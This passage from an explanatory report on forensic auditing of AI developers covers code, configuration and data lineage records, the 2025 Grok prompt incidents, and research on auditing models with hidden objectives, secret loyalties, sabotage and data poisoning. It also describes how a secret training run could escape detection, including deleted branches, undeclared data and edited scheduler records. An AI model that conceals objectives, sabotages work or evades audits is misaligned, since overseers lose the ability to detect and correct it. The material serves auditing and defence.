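Hosting services usually number reviews in order, so a missing number is another lead. A large company may produce dozens of oddities a week, so one alone means little, but several involving the same accounts over the same few days would be much harder to explain away.

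A more basic limitation of code history is that an engineer can fine-tune a model on any dataset with the same training program by changing only the configuration. The executives' helper in the invented case might therefore not have needed to commit any code.

### Settings outside the repository

A model's behaviour can change a great deal while its weights stay the same. The most obvious way to change it is to edit the system prompt. Developers can also use a feature flag, which turns part of a program on or off, often for selected users only, or a routing rule, which determines which checkpoint answers a given request. With a routing rule, the executives could use the same chat window as everyone else, but only their accounts would reach the private model.

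Companies often keep these settings in a database or an administrative console, separate from the main code, so that staff can switch off a faulty feature in seconds without waiting for a build, and so that people who aren't programmers can edit prompts. But a database may hold only the current value. If someone changes a routing rule in April and changes it back in June, auditors in November may see no sign of either change unless the database logged each edit.

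*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose customer complains that its chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which fine-tuned version of the model was live at the time, which prompt template and generation settings it used, how the feature flags were set, who approved the deployment and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. According to the paper, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, build logs, configuration files and email threads in many companies.

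One proposal is to collect these histories in a single chronological log. The training software would add an entry when a fine-tuning job starts or saves a checkpoint, recording the Git commit, the dataset version and a hash of the model. The serving software would add one whenever the configuration changes. People would record approvals and exceptions to the rules, with their reasons. A company could then require an approval before each deployment is completed, and an auditor could search for deployments without one.

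Such a log would save a forensic team weeks of work, but only if the software writes the entries. Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version, in which an engineer switches on logging by adding an argument to the training script. This works if the engineer cooperates, but someone running a secret job would leave the argument out, and the log would show no gap because no entry was ever written. A company could reduce this risk by building the logging into the system that launches jobs. Ojewale and colleagues also acknowledge that such a log shows the order of events but not that one event caused another.

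### Three changes to Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which answers questions in public on the social network X. Three times in 2025, the company explained an embarrassing change in Grok's behaviour by pointing to its instructions or to the code that supplies them. Its explanations are unusually specific for the industry, and an auditor with the internal records could have tested most of them.

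In February, users noticed that Grok's system prompt stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made it without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the company described the employee as someone who had come from OpenAI and had not fully absorbed xAI's culture. Both accounts call the block brief without giving its length in hours.

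Babuschkin also wrote that the employee had thought the change would help and made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". In the same post, which has since disappeared, he said that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it asked Grok to do.

In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa and continued for several hours, according to Platformer. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the company acknowledged that the change had bypassed its existing code review for prompts. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the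 public could comment on every change. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, it also promised further checks to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

The July episode was worse, with the bot praising Hitler, calling itself "MechaHitler" and suggesting ways to break into a user's house. This time xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, saying the update had gone live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and brought back old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of the company's explanation, which says that staff ran experiments to find the instructions responsible and identified three passages. One encouraged the bot to offend "people who are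 politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging.

The update was live for 16 hours. An anonymous Dutch-language page, *Groks instructies*, has a fuller copy of the statement, which says that xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July. That time is consistent with the 16 hours. xAI then deleted the old instructions, restructured the system, added monitoring and pre-release checks, and promised to publish the new prompt.

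### What the internal history could have added

The internal history of the February change could have shown which account made it, exactly when it was made and reversed, and any approval it received. It might also have shown whether the employee was responding to a written request.

For May, the most useful question is what "circumvented" meant. An administrator may have overridden the review requirement, a colleague may have approved the edit without reading it, or the employee may have changed the prompt in a live database, where the review rule did not apply. Each of these leaves different records and needs a different fix. Auditors could also have clarified the time, which xAI gave as 3:15 a.m. PST. California was on daylight time in May, so 3:15 PST was 4:15 local time. The company probably meant 3:15 local time, but the hour could matter to someone checking who was logged in.

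Soon afterwards Grok questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI had not clarified whether this was connected to the edit of 14 May. An auditor could have rebuilt the prompt as it stood before and after the edit and asked the model the same question with each version. One answer from each would not be conclusive, because the same model can answer the same question differently, but fifty from each would give good evidence of whether the edit had an effect.

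Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, wrote to members of Congress that the July incident involved "No alterations to model parameters, training data, or fine-tuning", according to Jewish Insider. Lim said the problem was confined to the layer connecting the bot to X. Musk had announced on 4 July that Grok had improved significantly, and on 9 July he announced a new version of the model, so outsiders could reasonably wonder whether the weights had changed as well. Auditors could check by comparing the hashes of the checkpoints that served the bot on 6 July and 8 July. If the hashes matched, Lim would be right about the parameters during those days. The auditors would need an earlier hash to find out what Musk's improvement had been.

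Auditors could also look up who wrote the old instructions, when xAI stopped using them, and who reviewed the 7 July update. xAI had promised in May to tighten the review of prompt edits, but this change arrived as a code update. It may have gone through an ordinary code review in which nobody noticed that it would alter the prompt.

### Why the published prompts were not enough

By July, the public could read Grok's prompts on GitHub. But the software developer Simon Willison noticed that the line about political correctness was missing from the history of published prompts (*Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*). He concluded that xAI's manual process for updating the repository was inadequate and recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it went live.

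Automatic publication would help, but it might not have caught this case. xAI said that the update had appended the old instructions to the bot's usual ones. If the program assembled the final prompt from several pieces, the published file could have been accurate and still have lacked some of the text the model received. An auditor should ask for the fully assembled text, logged when the serving program passes it to the model. Auditors also need the exact wording. In the copy on *Groks instructies*, xAI's statement quotes the same instruction once as "You tell like it is" and once as "You tell it like it is". This is surely a slip, but an auditor who searched the code for the wrong version would find no match.

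The public repository was more useful a week later. xAI said that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, had searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, and that when asked for its opinion, it had looked up what Musk or the company thought. xAI then changed the prompt, and Willison (2025) could link to the commit with the new lines. Change histories miss problems like the surname one, because the model's answer depended on what other people had posted online and could change without anyone at xAI editing a file.

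A chatbot's account of how it was changed is close to worthless as evidence, because it has no access to its developer's change history unless someone supplies it. During the July episode, Grok told users that Musk's recent "tweaks" had loosened its filters, and several members of Congress cited this in a letter to Musk. Asking a chatbot to repeat its own prompt is also unreliable. Willison relayed a report that Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version, refused to reveal its prompt. He later added that the refusal might have been a display fault, and that a prompt another user extracted might have been ordinary Grok's, found through a web search.

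### The Two Sigma trading models

A case from finance shows how much damage someone can do by changing only settings. In September 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Jian Wu with fraud. Wu is a former employee of Two Sigma, an investment firm that trades on the forecasts of computer models. The SEC alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023 he secretly manipulated at least fourteen models that he had created or helped create. Wu had told the firm that the models produced unique forecasts, but his changes allegedly made them copy the forecasts of the firm's existing models.

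The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that certain clients suffered at least $165 million in harm, which Two Sigma repaid, and that Wu collected millions of dollars in incentive pay. Federal prosecutors announced criminal charges the same day.

In a January 2025 order against the firm itself, the SEC had already found that Two Sigma kept some of the models' parameters in a database that many employees could edit freely. Staff had recognised the weakness by March 2019, but the firm did not fix it until August 2023. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the findings.

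An auditor who read only the models' code could have missed the scheme, because someone can change the numbers a program reads without changing the program. The firm's own staff did not stop it for 21 months, even though they could run the models at any time and had a strong financial interest in the models' performance.

AI developers use many similar numbers. During fine-tuning by reward, for example, the program may add up several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for accuracy, each multiplied by a weighting. Suppose the code also includes a score for favourable mentions of the company, with its weighting set to zero. Changing that zero to 0.2 would introduce an undeclared objective, but a reviewer of the code would see no change. Auditors would need every past value of the setting, who changed it, and who had permission to change it.

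### Is the code that auditors read the code that runs?

Everything so far assumes that the files in the repository are the ones the company uses. This can be hard to establish, as British inspectors found. In 2010, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, England, where security-cleared staff examined its products for the British government. Huawei paid for the centre, and from 2014 a board led by government security officials oversaw it.

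The inspectors could read Huawei's source code, which is the version of a program that people write. Telecoms equipment runs a binary, which is that code translated into machine instructions. To show that a binary came from particular source code, an inspector can repeat the translation and compare the results. But translation software often inserts the current time or the names of local folders, so two translations of the same code can differ even when nobody has tampered with them. Engineers can remove these differences to create a reproducible build.

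Huawei's build process was too disorderly for inspectors to confirm that the code they had reviewed was the code behind the software in British networks. Partly for that reason, the oversight board reported in 2018 and 2019 that it could give only limited assurance. Officials blamed the defects they found on poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had caused them. The precedent is discouraging because the inspectors had years of access and the supplier had a large commercial interest in satisfying them.

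At an AI developer, the question arises separately for code, configuration and weights.

**Code.** Companies usually package a program and everything it needs to run into a single file called an image. An auditor can hash the image on a machine of their choosing and look for that hash in the build logs, which name the commit the image was built from. A more suspicious auditor would rebuild the image from that commit, but might have trouble reproducing it exactly, as the inspectors of Huawei's code in Banbury did.

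A program may read a configuration file and then override parts of it with flags, command-line options or values from a database, so the auditor needs the settings the program actually ran with. Many programs can print these settings, and an engineer can add a few lines of code to those that can't, preferably while the auditor watches.

Auditors can't practically check a large model's weights by retraining it. A second training run would cost about as much as the first and probably wouldn't produce identical weights, because of tiny differences in how chips round and add numbers. Auditors can compare hashes instead, but engineers often convert a checkpoint before serving it, for example by rounding its weights to save memory, and any conversion changes the hash. In that case, the auditor can repeat the conversion on the registered checkpoint, which takes much less compute than training, and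 hash the result.

These checks work best for establishing what a server is running now. In November, an auditor can establish fairly well which weights a server is using that day. To find out which weights it used last spring, the auditor depends on whatever hashes the company's systems logged then, since engineers may have replaced the image, the settings and the weights many times.

### Tracing the executives' model

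In the invented case, the auditors would first ask for a full copy of the repositories, including deleted branches, and the server's logs of uploads, reviews and builds from March to June. They would also ask for every past value of the routing rules and feature flags, and for the repository copies on engineers' laptops.

Auditors who search these histories might easily find nothing, because a competent engineer could fine-tune the flagship with the company's standard program and a configuration file in a personal folder, and never upload either. If a search had a 30% chance of catching the run, and the probability that the run happened started at 0.3 as before, an empty search would lower that probability only to about 0.23.

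But people who are trying to be discreet make mistakes, and few of them think about the records that automated systems keep. Suppose an automated build log lists a commit from 9 April that the repository no longer contains. Someone deleted its branch in October, four days after the employee complained. An engineer on another team had downloaded the branch in the spring and still has it. The auditors recompute the commit's hash from that copy, and it matches the one in the build log.

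The commit adds one configuration file, which specifies a flagship checkpoint as the starting point and a folder for the results. This is good evidence that someone prepared the run, but not that the run took place, because engineers write many configurations they never use. The deletion is suspicious, though the auditors would have to check whether the server was clearing out old branches that week.

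The history of routing rules might then show that on 2 May an administrator created a rule sending requests from five accounts to a model missing from the company's internal list. If the accounts belong to executives, safety research is a less likely explanation. Auditors would need the access logs to find out whether any of the five accounts ever used the model.

The configuration file also names a data folder that the company has not declared. The folder is now empty, so the auditors would have to use other records to work out what it held in April.

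## What do data records show about how a model was trained?

The auditors may still be able to find out what the empty folder held in April, because training systems often keep a description of their data as well as the data itself. They could work it out if the developer kept a complete record of the data's lineage. Lineage records are probably most complete for big pretraining runs, which many people depend on, and least complete for small fine-tuning jobs like the one in the allegation.

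### What a complete record holds

Ojewale and colleagues set out what a developer should log about its pretraining data: where each component came from, how staff collected it and under what licence, how they filtered it, and which dataset versions came out. They would also log approvals, including exceptions for particular sources. An auditor needs these entries joined up, so that each one leads to the next:

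- Each source has an entry with its origin, licence and date of collection.
- Each filter has an entry with the commit of the program that applied it, and the number of documents that went in and came out.
- Each dataset version has a manifest, which lists its files with a hash for each. The hash of the manifest then identifies the whole version.
- Each run has an entry with its starting checkpoint, its dataset versions and its mixture, meaning the share of training that came from each dataset.
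- Each checkpoint has an entry with its own hash and the run that produced it.

Auditors can easily overlook filters. If someone removes every article critical of the company from a news dataset, an auditor would find nothing objectionable in the articles that remain. Only the filter's code and the drop in the document count would reveal the change.

An auditor can use the mixture, the share of training tokens drawn from each dataset, to calculate how much of a dataset was used in training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the mixture for OpenAI's GPT-3. The model was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or word fragments), 8% of them from Books2, a dataset of 55 billion tokens. Training therefore used about 24 billion tokens from Books2, a little under half of the dataset.

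An auditor can run the same sum in reverse to look for undeclared data. The number of tokens a run processed is

steps × sequences per step × tokens per sequence.

A fine-tuning job with 4,000 steps, 128 sequences per step and 4,096 tokens per sequence processed about 2.1 billion tokens. If the declared datasets and their mixture account for only 1.9 billion, the other 0.2 billion are unexplained. They may be padding, or come from a dataset that the run read twice. This check could catch a helper who secretly added data to a job already on the company's list, unless the helper also removed an equal amount of declared data.

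### Following a checkpoint back and a dataset forward

To find out what data a checkpoint was trained on, auditors hash the file and use the hash to look up the run that produced it. They read the run's manifests and check the files on disk against them. Then they do the same for the checkpoint that the run started from, and continue until they reach a run that began with random weights. A released model may build on a dozen earlier checkpoints, and the data used to train any of them can affect how it behaves.

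To trace a suspicious dataset to the models trained on it, auditors search every manifest for the hashes of its files, list the runs that read those files, and then list every checkpoint descended from those runs. A hash search misses a copy in which someone changed a single character, so it is worth searching for long shared passages too.

Knowing how engineers derive one model from another also helps auditors find files they might otherwise miss. Engineers often fine-tune a model by leaving its original weights unchanged and training a small set of corrections, called a LoRA adapter. For a weight matrix *W*, the adapter stores two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and the serving program uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, a common size, contains 2 × 8,192 × 16, or about 262,000, which is 0.4% of that total. The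 executives' private model might therefore be a file that fits on a memory stick and works only with the flagship, and auditors who looked only for files the size of a checkpoint would miss it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real but harmless trace of this kind. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Several months later, staff noticed that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. They compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

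The habit had also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for the later GPT-5.5, they found many examples containing goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI thinks a model learned the habit from the reward and developers then trained on that model's outputs, creating a feedback loop. A forward trace should therefore include datasets containing an affected model's outputs.

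OpenAI's staff wanted the answer and could measure the behaviour in ordinary traffic, two advantages that a forensic auditor may lack. Even so, GPT-5.5 had started training before they found the cause. Auditors who cannot query the executives' model cannot measure its behaviour and must start from the files.

### The hidden-objective experiment

A 2025 Anthropic experiment gives some idea of how much data access helps auditors. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues hid an objective in a model and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The objective was to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, even when their scores are wrong.

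*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers trained a model to have a hidden aim. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes or for country populations in brackets. They then trained it to act on most of these biases, holding a few back. The model exploited the held-back biases as well, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just the specific behaviours it was trained on. They also trained it to conceal the aim from anyone who asked.

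Three teams received the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it. Between them, the successful teams used searches of the training data, prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. All three relied on the data at some stage. This is understandable, because an auditor who notices chocolate in a savoury recipe can search the data for "chocolate" and find a document stating that reward models rate chocolate highly.

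This is decent evidence that prompts alone may be insufficient, but weaker evidence that data in particular helps, because the three successful teams also had the weights and only one team had neither. The researchers had also planted the objective using documents that described it in plain English, so anyone who searched the data could find it. An executive who wanted a model to favour the company would more likely train it on examples of favouritism, without documents describing the objective.

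In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported how well AI agents played the same game. Unlike people, who know the answer after one round, agents can play repeatedly. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for searching the training data and for interpreting the model's internal activity were both key to winning. Anthropic had developed the agents on this game, so the success rates may overstate their ability.

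### Later experiments, with and without the data

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) come closer to isolating how much access to training data helps an auditor. They had an AI auditor rate the risk of eight harmful fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones. Their main measure is roughly the probability that a harmful job gets a higher risk score than a harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. An auditor that could only query the models reached 0.563, while one that could only read the training data reached 0.849.

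Combining the two lowered the figure to 0.788, perhaps because more probing also revealed faults in the harmless models. With every tool available, the auditor caught 56.2% of harmful jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The false-alarm rate is a rough estimate because it is based on 100 audits of the five harmless models.

The executives' project might resemble what Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, call a secret loyalty, in which a model covertly serves one person's interests and otherwise behaves normally. They fine-tuned open models to encourage extreme acts that would help a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views of that kind. Five prompting techniques found nothing in any of these models unless the auditor already knew the politician's name. Even then, the best technique worked 17% of the time on the model whose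 loyalty was easiest to detect.

The loyalty was easier to detect in the training data. Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations, which taught the loyalty, into ordinary ones in different proportions. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of those were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, three got the highest rating, and one of those was poisoned. A random 100 from the first mixture should contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so the top rating probably missed more than half of them. But Lamerton and Roger point out that finding one would be enough to start an investigation. The poisoned conversations were also fairly blatant, since they encouraged violence, and favouritism towards a company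 might be harder to spot.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an auditor can identify a model's hidden behaviour without its training data. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave an AI investigator various tools for questioning the models or looking inside them. With the best tool and ten guesses, the investigator identified the behaviour 58% of the time. Success averaged 22.2% on the hardest group, which had been trained on example conversations and then given the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Models trained on documents describing their behaviour were easier to audit, so the 2025 game may have been comparatively easy.

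Questioning can work well on a model that doesn't conceal its behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. A human auditor working with an AI agent identified all three within two hours and did not accuse either of two harmless models. The agent's own summaries and scores flagged only one of the three, because the evidence in single conversations got lost among thousands of others. Auditors who use AI to read a large dataset should expect the same problem and read the worst individual examples themselves.

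All these experiments assume that the auditor has the right dataset. A company that hides a model will presumably hide the training data too, so the auditor may first have to find it.

### What courts have found in training records

Copyright lawsuits have let hostile outsiders examine training records that developers would probably not have shared voluntarily. After The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, OpenAI let lawyers and experts for the Times and other newspapers search its training data on two virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware. A related case brought by authors in California had stricter rules. Visitors worked in a secure room at OpenAI's office, on a computer without internet access, and could take notes but not copy training data into them.

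According to a letter from the newspapers' lawyers, OpenAI engineers erased the programs and search results saved on one of the machines on 14 November 2024, after the newspapers' side had spent more than 150 hours searching. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the folder structure and file names. The newspapers said they could therefore no longer use it to show where their articles had gone into OpenAI's models, but that they had no reason to think the erasure was intentional. OpenAI replied that the newspapers had requested a configuration change to the machine, which affected only a drive meant for temporary storage. Under either account, the searchers had left their work on a machine that OpenAI controlled, and forensic auditors should avoid doing the same.

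Another dispute concerns data that no longer exists. In 2022, before the lawsuits, OpenAI deleted Books1 and Books2, which it had obtained from Library Genesis (LibGen), an online collection of pirated books. The GPT-3 paper still shows how much of that model's training came from Books2, but it doesn't explain the deletion. OpenAI at first attributed the deletion to "non-use" and later argued that its reasons were confidential legal advice. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that OpenAI had lost the right to keep them confidential by shifting its position, and ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion. OpenAI said it would appeal.

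In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the data still existed. Judge William Alsup wrote in his June 2025 ruling that Anthropic downloaded Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 pirated books, in 2021, and then at least five million copies from LibGen. In 2022 it took at least two million more from another pirate library. Anthropic kept all of these in a central library, and its staff selected books from it for training. Alsup held that training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use but that this did not excuse keeping the pirated library.

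Alsup let authors sue as a group over the two larger collections but not over Books3, because its records identified books less reliably. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The settlement covered roughly 480,000 works, far fewer than the seven million files, partly because many files were duplicates or contained books without the necessary copyright registration.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the plaintiffs, a group of book authors, filed evidence that Meta had downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes from pirate libraries by torrent, where users fetch pieces of a file from one another. Their best-known exhibits were messages, including one from 2023 in which an engineer wrote that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right". Another was about keeping the downloads off Facebook's servers to reduce the risk of someone tracing them to the company. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for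 Meta on whether it could train on the plaintiffs' books, but left open their claim that it had also shared pirated books with other users while downloading.

The two sorts of evidence did different work in each case:

| Case | Data and download records | Messages between staff |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times v. OpenAI* | Whether the newspapers' articles were in the training data | Why OpenAI deleted Books1 and Books2, the subject of Judge Wang's order |
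| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Which pirated books Anthropic held, and when it got them | That its chief executive wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of lawful sources |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | How much Meta downloaded, and from which libraries | That staff had doubts, and that approval followed an escalation to "MZ", presumably Mark Zuckerberg |

In the invented case, data records could similarly show what the secret run used, but auditors would probably need messages or interviews to show that executives ordered it. The court cases also show that holding a file is different from training on it. Alsup treated the library and the training copies separately, and auditors who find an undeclared dataset will need the run's own records to link that dataset to the run.

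The plaintiffs' lawyers had a big advantage over forensic auditors because they knew what they were looking for. Someone searching for a newspaper's articles can use the articles as search terms. The employee in the invented case alleges only that the data was "undisclosed", so the auditors would have to compare all the data used in the run with all the data the company declared.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

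When data records are unavailable, a model's weights may still contain some evidence of whether it was adapted from an earlier model. At the end of June 2025, Huawei released the 72 billion weights of its model Pangu Pro MoE. Within days, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed on GitHub that Huawei had adapted it from Qwen 2.5 14B, a smaller model from its Chinese rival Alibaba, rather than training it from scratch.

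Pangu and Qwen each have a few dozen layers, and each layer has several matrices of weights for attention, the mechanism that relates words in a text to one another. HonestAGI calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in each matrix and plotted a curve for each model from the first layer to the last. The two curves had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. Comparing standard deviations is sensible because someone who copies a model can reorder its internal units without changing its behaviour. Reordering ruins a number-by-number comparison but does not change the standard deviation.

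Critics objected that a curve of a few dozen points omits nearly all the information in billions of weights, and that models with similar designs and training may have similar curves even if they are unrelated. Defenders of Pangu applied the method to other models and reported correlations of around 0.85 between pairs that nobody had accused of sharing an ancestor. If so, 0.927 is high but not extraordinary. Judging how suspicious it is would require scores from many unrelated pairs and from many pairs in which one model is known to derive from the other.

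Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim, saying that Pangu Pro MoE was not "based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and that its developers had used some open-source code in line with the licences. Soon afterwards, an anonymous person who claimed to work on Pangu alleged in a long GitHub post that another team at Huawei had taken Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 110B, added layers to bring it to about 135 billion parameters, and presented the result as its own. The post's most detailed allegation involves a different pair of models from the pair HonestAGI analysed, so either could be true without the other, although people often cite the post as confirmation of HonestAGI's analysis.

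An examiner with access to Huawei's training records could have made much faster progress. The simplest check would have been to look at the first few entries in the loss log. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A model with random weights does about as well as guessing evenly among all *V* tokens in its vocabulary, which gives a loss of ln *V*, or about 11.9 for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. A run that starts from a trained model usually begins far lower, perhaps around 2, though adding layers can raise the loss for a while. An examiner could also compare the earliest checkpoints with Qwen, since any resemblance should be strongest there, and re-run a short stretch of training to test whether the log is genuine.

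If the auditors in the invented case find a suspicious checkpoint, weight comparison should be easier because they can compare it directly with the flagship. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so the correlation between the two models' weights would be close to 1 if the checkpoint was fine-tuned from the flagship, and close to 0 if the two were trained from different random starts. Rounding the weights to save memory changes a file's hash completely but barely affects this correlation. The comparison would establish which model the checkpoint came from, but the auditors would learn very little from it about the data used to fine-tune it.

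### Small amounts, synthetic data and rewards

A very small part of a dataset can matter. Lamerton and Roger cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, who found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour during pretraining, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 like this. If auditors read a random sample of 10,000, the probability that it includes even one is

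1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.025.

Auditors would have to read about 1.2 million documents for a 95% chance of encountering a poisoned one, and they would still have to recognise it. Comparing manifests is more promising. If someone added the poisoned documents between two versions of the dataset, auditors can compare the file hashes to find which files changed, however small the addition.

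Synthetic data, which a model has written, poses a different problem, because the text may not reveal why it was generated. To train their saboteurs, Treutlein and colleagues told a model to sabotage Anthropic's work, collected its responses, and deleted the instruction and the model's private reasoning before training on the rest. Some responses were blatant sabotage, such as deleting test data, but others, which they had asked the model to make hard to detect, looked like slightly poor advice. An auditor who read only the finished dataset might attribute these to carelessness, but the original instruction would show that they were deliberate.

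In subliminal learning, a model picks up another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. Egler and colleagues tested their auditor on eight attacks, including one that trained a model only on number sequences from a misaligned model. The auditor detected this attack least often, and reading the numbers more carefully would probably not help much. A lineage record for synthetic data should therefore identify the checkpoint that generated the data and the prompts that staff used, so that auditors can examine the source.

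Reinforcement learning leaves less fixed text to inspect, because the model writes much of the text during training, as it attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. The developer chooses the tasks, the environments (the simulated settings where the model acts) and the grader in advance. The grader may be a language model with written instructions. A task list can look innocent even when the grader rewards loyalty to the chief executive, so auditors need every version of the grader's instructions and code, and a sample of attempts with their scores.

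Auditors also need to know what information the grader received. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's accidental grading of the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers try not to reward or punish this reasoning, in case the model learns to leave out anything incriminating. OpenAI built a system to scan its past runs for this error and found that graders had received the reasoning during part of the training of several recent models. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

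Anthropic had made a similar mistake, accidentally training against the model's chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was at least the second independent incident at the company, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Nobody at either company seems to have intended the mistake. The staff who ran the training did not know what text their graders received, so auditors should check the logs rather than rely on what staff remember.

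OpenAI concluded that the error had probably done little harm, and the reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed, but acknowledged that this conclusion depended heavily on trusting OpenAI. OpenAI would not disclose how much reinforcement learning it had done, which was commercially sensitive, and without that figure an outsider could not tell whether a weak effect had added up to a strong one. The reviewer wrote that the evidence would not convince someone who assumed that OpenAI had reported selectively. A forensic auditor has to consider that possibility, and would need to see the undisclosed figure.

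### What the folder held

In the invented case, the company's register of datasets has no entry for the folder named in the April configuration file. But suppose the storage system takes a nightly inventory, and the 10 April inventory lists the sizes and hashes of 61 files in the folder. The auditors then hash every file in the company's other storage and look for matches.

Fifty-eight of the files match a customer-service dataset that the company has declared. One of the remaining three matches a file in a data engineer's personal folder. That file contains 12,000 example conversations that somebody made from employees' private messages, and it appears in no declared dataset. For the last two files, the auditors have only a size and a hash, which they could use to recognise a copy but not to work out the contents.

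This is good evidence that someone assembled undeclared data for the run. The data engineer may have an innocent explanation, for instance that the company's lawyers stopped the project before anyone trained on the messages. The auditors would check the job scheduler to find out whether a machine ever read the folder.

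## Could a secret training run be found in job and hardware records?

The scheduler tracks jobs rather than files, so its records would show which jobs ran on which machines in April but not which machines read the folder. The storage system may have logged which machines opened the files. If the company still had both sets of records, the auditors could link the data to a particular job.

### What a scheduler records

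Slurm is a free scheduler used by many research clusters and maintained by the company SchedMD. According to SchedMD's guide *Accounting and Resource Limits*, even Slurm's most basic record of a finished job can include the job's name, the user's name, the machines it ran on, its start and end times, and whether it succeeded or crashed. Slurm can also record the separate steps within a job. Users choose the job names, so a name like "test2" may not reveal what the job did.

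Administrators choose how much detail Slurm keeps, and one setting stops it from storing any job information in the accounting database. Records can also go missing by accident. If the database is unreachable for long enough, Slurm's queue of waiting records fills up and Slurm starts dropping them.

Administrators can also set Slurm to delete records past a certain age, such as 12 months. SchedMD says Slurm does not archive deleted jobs by default. A company that deleted job records after six months would have lost April's by November. Job details are often deleted sooner. In the support request *PurgeJobEnvAfter PurgeJobScriptAfter needed* (Senator, 2023), a user at one computing site says the site keeps its job history indefinitely but needs job scripts for only two to eight weeks. An auditor would use the script to identify which program and configuration file a job used. Staff at the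 same site had also edited the database directly, on SchedMD's advice, to stop it growing too large. Direct edits can therefore have an ordinary explanation, but anyone who can make them can probably also remove a single job's record.

Some companies instead use Kubernetes, a general-purpose system for running programs across many machines. It keeps little history. By default it deletes its event log after an hour, and many companies set it to delete finished jobs. An auditor would depend on whatever logs the company had chosen to store elsewhere.

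### Traces outside the scheduler

A training run also affects systems that the scheduler's administrators may not control:

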